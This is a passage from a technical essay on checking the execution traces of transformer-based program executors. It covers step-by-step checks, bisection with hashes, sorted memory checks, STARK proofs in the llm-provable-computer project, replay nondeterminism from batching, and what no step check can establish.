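If Percepta's machine had calculated 3 + 5 as 9 and continued, the trace would contain `09` where the correct one has `08`, and the output would be `out(09)`.

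| Instruction | What the program and earlier entries require | What the trace contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i32.const` 3 | value 3, stack depth +1 | value 3, +1 | pass |
| `i32.const` 5 | value 5, stack depth +1 | value 5, +1 | pass |
| `i32.add` | value 8, stack depth −1 | value 9, −1 | fail |
| `output` | the top value on the stack, now 9 | `out(09)` | pass |
| none left | halt | `halt` | pass |

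Only the addition fails the check. The output step passes because it correctly outputs the value on the stack, even though that value is wrong. If someone had instead altered the addition's result after the run and left `out(08)` alone, both steps would fail.

The last item in the algorithm isolates the fault. A checker that continued with its own result of 8 would also reject `out(09)` and, in a long program, every later step that depended on the sum.

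### Why random checks miss a single error

In a longer program, the wrong 9 might set how many times a loop runs. The loop would then run one time too many, and every step of the extra iteration would follow the rules. A run of a million steps can therefore produce a wrong result even if only one step is invalid.

If a million-step trace contains one bad step, checking 1,000 random steps has a 0.1% chance of finding it. An even chance would require checking half the trace. But if 1,000 of the steps were wrong, the same sample would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to estimate a trained executor's error rate, but a poor way of confirming that a particular run is correct.

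Percepta's trace records only changes in stack depth, so checking one step near the end means processing most of the trace, unless someone has saved the full state at regular intervals.

### What a full check adds to an outside run

A checker that fetches each instruction, finds its operands and computes the result is an interpreter that also compares its results with the trace. It could run the program directly, without the transformer, and much faster.

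Checking each step helps find faults in an executor, but it gains nothing if one only wants the right answer. Comparing only the final outputs of the transformer and an interpreter shows that something went wrong, but not where. It also misses errors that don't affect the output, such as a wrong value that the program never reads, even though the same fault might make the next run's output wrong.

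With saved states, checking a trace can also be faster than running the program. The program's steps have to happen in order, but a hundred computers can each check a different stretch of the finished trace at the same time, confirming that it leads from one saved state to the next.

A reader can check some answers without checking the steps. A completed Sudoku grid is correct if the clues are unchanged and each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. The same check works on a grid returned by a tool call. But if a solver reports that a puzzle has no solution, there is no grid to check, so the reader has to check the steps instead.

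### Finding where two runs diverge

If two machines run the same program and get different results, bisection finds the step where they first diverged. For traces of a million steps, one first compares them up to step 500,000. If they match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so about 20 are enough. In the five-entry example above, the correct and faulty traces agree through entry 2 and differ at entry 3, so the fault is in entry 3.

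The machines can compare traces by exchanging very little data. Each machine can save a hash after every step. The hash is a short fingerprint of everything the machine has written so far, and different traces almost certainly have different hashes. A million 32-byte hashes take 32 megabytes, but the machines have to exchange only about 20 pairs to find the first step where they differ. Someone then has to check only that step to decide which machine was right.

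Both machines still have to complete the run, so bisection saves work only for the person who settles the disagreement. It also can't find an error that both machines make, so it is better to compare the transformer with a conventional interpreter than with a second copy of itself.

### Checking memory by sorting

The hardest part of a step check is confirming that each read returns the value last written to its address, because that write may be hundreds of thousands of steps earlier. An ordinary checker looks up the value in its table of current values. Another method is to sort all the reads and writes by address, and by time within each address, so that each read directly follows the read or write whose value it must match.

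In the following list, the program writes 2 to cell 7, then 9 to cell 4, then 1 to cell 7. The final read of cell 7 is wrong.

| Cell | Time | Access | Value | Same as the row above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | write | 9 | not needed |
| 4 | 5 | read | 9 | yes |
| 7 | 1 | write | 2 | not needed |
| 7 | 3 | read | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 4 | write | 1 | not needed |
| 7 | 6 | read | 2 | no |

The read at time 6 returned 2, the old value, instead of 1. A transformer makes this error when its attention selects an outdated record. Percepta's trace records results but not reads, so a program would have to reconstruct the reads before sorting.

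For someone with the whole trace and enough memory, sorting is slower than using a table. But after sorting, each test involves only two neighbouring rows, which suits the proof systems described below. Another method is to summarise the whole memory in a single hash and prove each access with a chain of further hashes. In *Introducing Distaff*, a forum thread about an early machine of this kind, the developer estimates that this would take more than 100 operations per read or write.

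A proof system also has to check that no access was added or dropped during sorting. It encodes each access as a number a, picks a random number r, and multiplies the values (r − a) for each list. Two lists with the same accesses give the same product, whatever their order. If the accesses differ, the products almost certainly differ, provided the system chooses r only after both lists are fixed.

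### Proofs that a verifier can check quickly

A STARK (scalable transparent argument of knowledge) is a cryptographic proof that a computation followed its rules. A verifier can check the proof without repeating the computation. *Scalable* means that the checking work grows slowly with the length of the run, and *transparent* means that the system needs no secret setup.

The proof starts from an execution trace, which LambdaClass' *Comparing STARK provers* describes as a large table of the values in the machine's registers. Each row holds the machine's state at one step. As Espejel and Stark, in *Why Transformers Fit STARKs*, explain, the proof has to show that each row follows from a local rule and that each step begins in the state where the previous one ended. The system writes these rules as equations. For an addition, the equation would be

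new value − old value − operand = 0

Further equations fix the first and last rows, so that the run starts with the right program and inputs and ends with the claimed output.

If the verifier picked random rows from this table, it would miss a single bad step, just as it would in an ordinary trace. The prover, the program that makes the proof, therefore treats each column as points on a polynomial curve and computes many more points on the same curve. Two different curves of the same limited degree can meet at only a few points. If the prover computes four times as many points as the table has rows, changing one cell therefore changes more than three quarters of the points the verifier might check in that column.

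The prover publishes a hash of the extended table, which stops it from changing the table unnoticed. The hash also determines which random positions the prover has to reveal. The verifier tests the equations at those positions and runs a separate test to confirm that the columns lie on curves of limited degree. The proof grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of steps.

### The llm-provable-computer project

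AbdelStark's *Transformer VM* presents the current version of llm-provable-computer, the Percepta-inspired build that keeps a separate history of writes for each memory address. The build compiles programs in a small assembly language into a transformer, runs them and produces a STARK proof of the run.

The proof shows that the program has a valid run, under the ordinary rules of the instruction set, from the initial state to the claimed final state. It doesn't show that the transformer's weights produced this run. Before making a proof, the software runs the transformer and a conventional interpreter side by side and stops if they disagree, but the cryptographic proof doesn't cover this comparison. AbdelStark states this limit and adds that the project does not prove the workings of a transformer with ordinary softmax attention.

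The main prover handles arithmetic, memory, the stack and jumps, but not bitwise operations or comparisons. This is enough for a recursive factorial program. A newer, experimental prover accepts only a fixed set of examples, including addition, multiplication, a counter, Fibonacci numbers, a 2 × 2 matrix multiplication and four programs shaped like parts of a transformer.

AbdelStark's measurements are for a program that calculates the eighth Fibonacci number, 21, in 103 steps:

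| Setting | Points computed per row | Random checks | Conjectured security | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 2 | 4 bits | 7–12 seconds |
| Routine testing | 4 | 16 | 32 bits | about 29 seconds |
| Heavier | 8 | 16 | 48 bits | about 61 seconds |

With 4 bits of security, a false proof would pass about once in 16 attempts, and with 32 bits about once in 4.3 billion. A cheat can make the attempts privately and publish only the one that succeeds, so 32 bits is suitable for catching accidents but not fraud. According to L2BEAT, Stwo, a prover that StarkWare developed for blockchains, has a target of 96 bits plus another 30 from a puzzle that adds computation to each attempt.

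Running the Fibonacci program takes about 10 milliseconds, so the 32-bit proof takes roughly 3,000 times as long. The project's simple prover is probably responsible for much of the difference. According to its developer, *Qingming-STARK-G64*, a prover for consumer graphics cards, produces a proof for about a million rows in 337 milliseconds, although those rows may be much simpler than a processor's state.

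After checking the STARK proof, the project's verifier currently runs the program again on both the transformer and the interpreter to confirm that they agree. This makes the proof unnecessary, because the main advantage of a STARK is that it lets someone check a result without rerunning the program.

Comparing different runtimes may be more useful. The project can run a program on four engines in lockstep and stop at the first step where they disagree. The engines are its own transformer code, a conventional interpreter, and versions based on two other machine-learning formats, Burn and ONNX. A related command compares the transformer with ONNX and records the number of the first step that differs and the reason. Agreement is good evidence against bugs in any one engine. But Burn uses the same compiled weights as the transformer, and the ONNX version is an export from the same project, so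 a compiler error would probably affect all three. Only comparison with the conventional interpreter would reveal it, and even that would miss an error if the developer had misunderstood an instruction and implemented it the same wrong way in every engine.

### The same proofs for an ordinary interpreter

None of these methods needs a transformer. Any interpreter that records its run can supply the table for a STARK, and companies already use STARKs this way. A normal run of a program in Cairo, a language designed for such proofs, produces a trace file and a memory file, which StarkWare's *Stwo Cairo* takes as input.

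Espejel and Stark argue that a transformer's decoding loop suits STARKs because it repeats similar work and passes a state from each step to the next, but they add that this doesn't automatically make STARKs the best choice. An ordinary interpreter has the same two properties, and its steps are far smaller. A proof that Percepta's weights carried out an addition would have to cover around 320,000 multiplications for its five tokens, whereas a proof of the addition itself needs little more than one equation. It therefore makes sense for llm-provable-computer to prove the instructions rather than the network, but the resulting proof is about a program that could have run without a transformer.

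The proof software also has to be correct. An early version of Stwo Cairo came with a warning that it was "not yet sound", meaning it might accept proofs of false claims. Two consultants spent four weeks on the first of four phases of zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026), which covers a proof system for ordinary programs.

### Replaying a run

One can also rerun the network on the same prompt and compare the output tokens. With greedy decoding, the two runs should match, but this isn't guaranteed on most servers.

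The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floats, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, because rounding removes each 1 in turn, while 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a prompt can produce different tokens in a batch than alone, even with greedy decoding, if the two highest scores are close enough for a difference in the last digit to reverse them. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which identifies the changing batch size as the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying answers.

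Most of these differences have no effect because the same token still has the highest score. But once one token differs, later steps build on different text and the runs move further apart, as *LLM-42* (2026) points out. In an execution trace, a different token usually means a different value or instruction.

Recent work offers several remedies, most of which slow the model down. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics card, so that batch size no longer affects the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a performance overhead of 61.5% for that version and 34.35% for its own. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the usual fast kernels and pads batches to a constant shape, because these kernels generally give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch if the shape stays the same.

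Fixing the kernels isn't enough if the surrounding software varies. *Vosti* (2026) explains that servers may also split up a prompt or recompute part of the cache, and that the whole system must give the kernels the same data each time. *DiFR* (2025) says that if the hardware and software are identical, a verifier can repeat the run once and require an exact match. Real services often use several types of graphics card and different software, so an outsider may not be able to recreate the original setup.

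Compiled executors are much less sensitive to this than ordinary language models. Floats add whole numbers exactly in any order, as long as every partial sum stays within the range of whole numbers the format can represent. In the output method described earlier, the right token also scores a full point higher than its neighbours, so small rounding errors in the running sums can't change the choice. These protections don't hold outside the safe range, as in the earlier case of address 4,097 in 32-bit floats.

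Neither a trained executor nor the general model that writes the program has a guaranteed lead of this kind. In a combined system, the general model might write a different program on a second run, and the two traces would then have little in common. An investigator should therefore save the program's tokens and replay only the execution.

A perfect replay shows only that the network does the same thing twice. If its weights calculate 3 + 5 as 9, they will do so every time. A step check detects this error using only the recorded tokens and whole-number arithmetic, without the original weights or hardware.

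### What Percepta's guarantee depends on

For Tzamos's unproved guarantee to hold, a correct compiled solver isn't enough. At least four other things have to work.

The first step is compilation. One compiler translates the C source into WebAssembly, and another turns the description of the WebAssembly machine into weights. The guarantee starts from the compiled solver, so someone who has only checked the C source also has to trust the C compiler. *ForTress* (2026) describes two ways to gain that trust. One is to use CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning. The other is translation validation, which tests each compiled program against its source. *ForTress* also warns that proving an idealised translation correct doesn't prove that the software that implements it is correct.

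Percepta's compiler has the evaluator and reference interpreter mentioned earlier, but apparently no published proof. Because Percepta's interpreter uses the same weights for every program, validating that one set of weights would be enough. A proof may also take less work than it used to. Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how an AI coding agent, guided by a human, wrote a 7,800-line proof for one stage of a compiler in about 96 hours. A similar stage had taken human experts several months. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) shows that formal proofs about transformer weights are possible. It provides weights for Boolean circuits and a proof in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the proof doesn't cover Percepta's machine.

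The numbers also have to stay within range. Sah's arithmetic circuits are the clearest example of how a proof can depend on the number format. A carry in these circuits is certain to be right if the total error stays below 0.5. For column sums up to 81, Sah proves that the error is below 0.15 in 32-bit floats. In bfloat16, the worst-case error exceeds 0.5 for sums above 28, so for larger sums he can only report that the circuit usually works. Granite got about one problem in 120 wrong in bfloat16, and none when the circuit ran in 32 bits. Tzamos gives no such bounds for addresses, stack depths or trace lengths.

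Each lookup must also return only the latest value, which depends on hard-max attention and a suitable rule for repeated writes. AbdelStark's project allows only hard-max attention for runs it proves.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the software that runs the network. A bug in the convex-hull search could delete a key that a later step needs, and the attention head would return the wrong value. Running the same program with and without the fast search would test for this. Percepta's code evidently supports both, because *mlx-transformer-vm* lists a standard cache and a hull cache among the parts of the original it has yet to copy.

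Exhaustive testing can replace a proof when the number of cases is small. Adding two bytes and a carry has only 131,072 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Lookups are harder to test this way because they depend on the whole history of the run. Testing a random sample is no substitute. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), some trained programs passed every sampled test, yet a systematic search found inputs on which they failed. After retraining on more varied examples, some versions of a counting program answered every input in the tested range correctly, but such searches take so much computation that they are limited to small ranges. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise notes that formal proofs about trained transformers have so far been restricted to small models.

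Deliberately written weights should be easier to verify. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which covers networks that a language model writes from a specification, attributes this to the weights' simple values (small integers or short binary fractions).

Checking every step of a run can replace the guarantee for that run. If every entry passes, the weights, number format, attention and decoder all worked well enough that time, though they might fail on another run. The check does not cover the C compiler, because it starts from the WebAssembly program.

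### What no step check can establish

A step check takes the program as given, so it can't detect that the model wrote the wrong one. Suppose someone asks how many days a trip from the 3rd to the 5th will last, and the model writes a program that subtracts 3 from 5. The program outputs 2 and every step passes, but the right answer is 3 if the traveller counts both the first and last day.

A formal specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, would allow a further check. But someone has to write the specification, and a language model may specify the wrong thing. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* discusses this problem for TLA+, a language for specifying how a system's state may change. A model asked to specify Raft, a well-known method for keeping several servers in agreement, may just recall a published example. To specify Etcd, a real program with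 its own way of dividing up the work, the model has to understand its code. In the trip example, a specification helps only if its author has asked which days count.

The inputs may also be wrong. If the user mistypes the 3rd as the 8th, or the model copies the wrong date from an email, the checker can only confirm that the machine used the number in the program, and needs the original email to find the mistake.

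Finally, the model has to report the output correctly. A run can end with `out(08)` and the model can still give the user 80 as the result. Similarly, in Sah's experiments, Granite misread digits that the circuit had calculated correctly. The harness can prevent copying errors by inserting the output directly into the answer, but the model still writes the words around it, including the unit, such as days or weeks.
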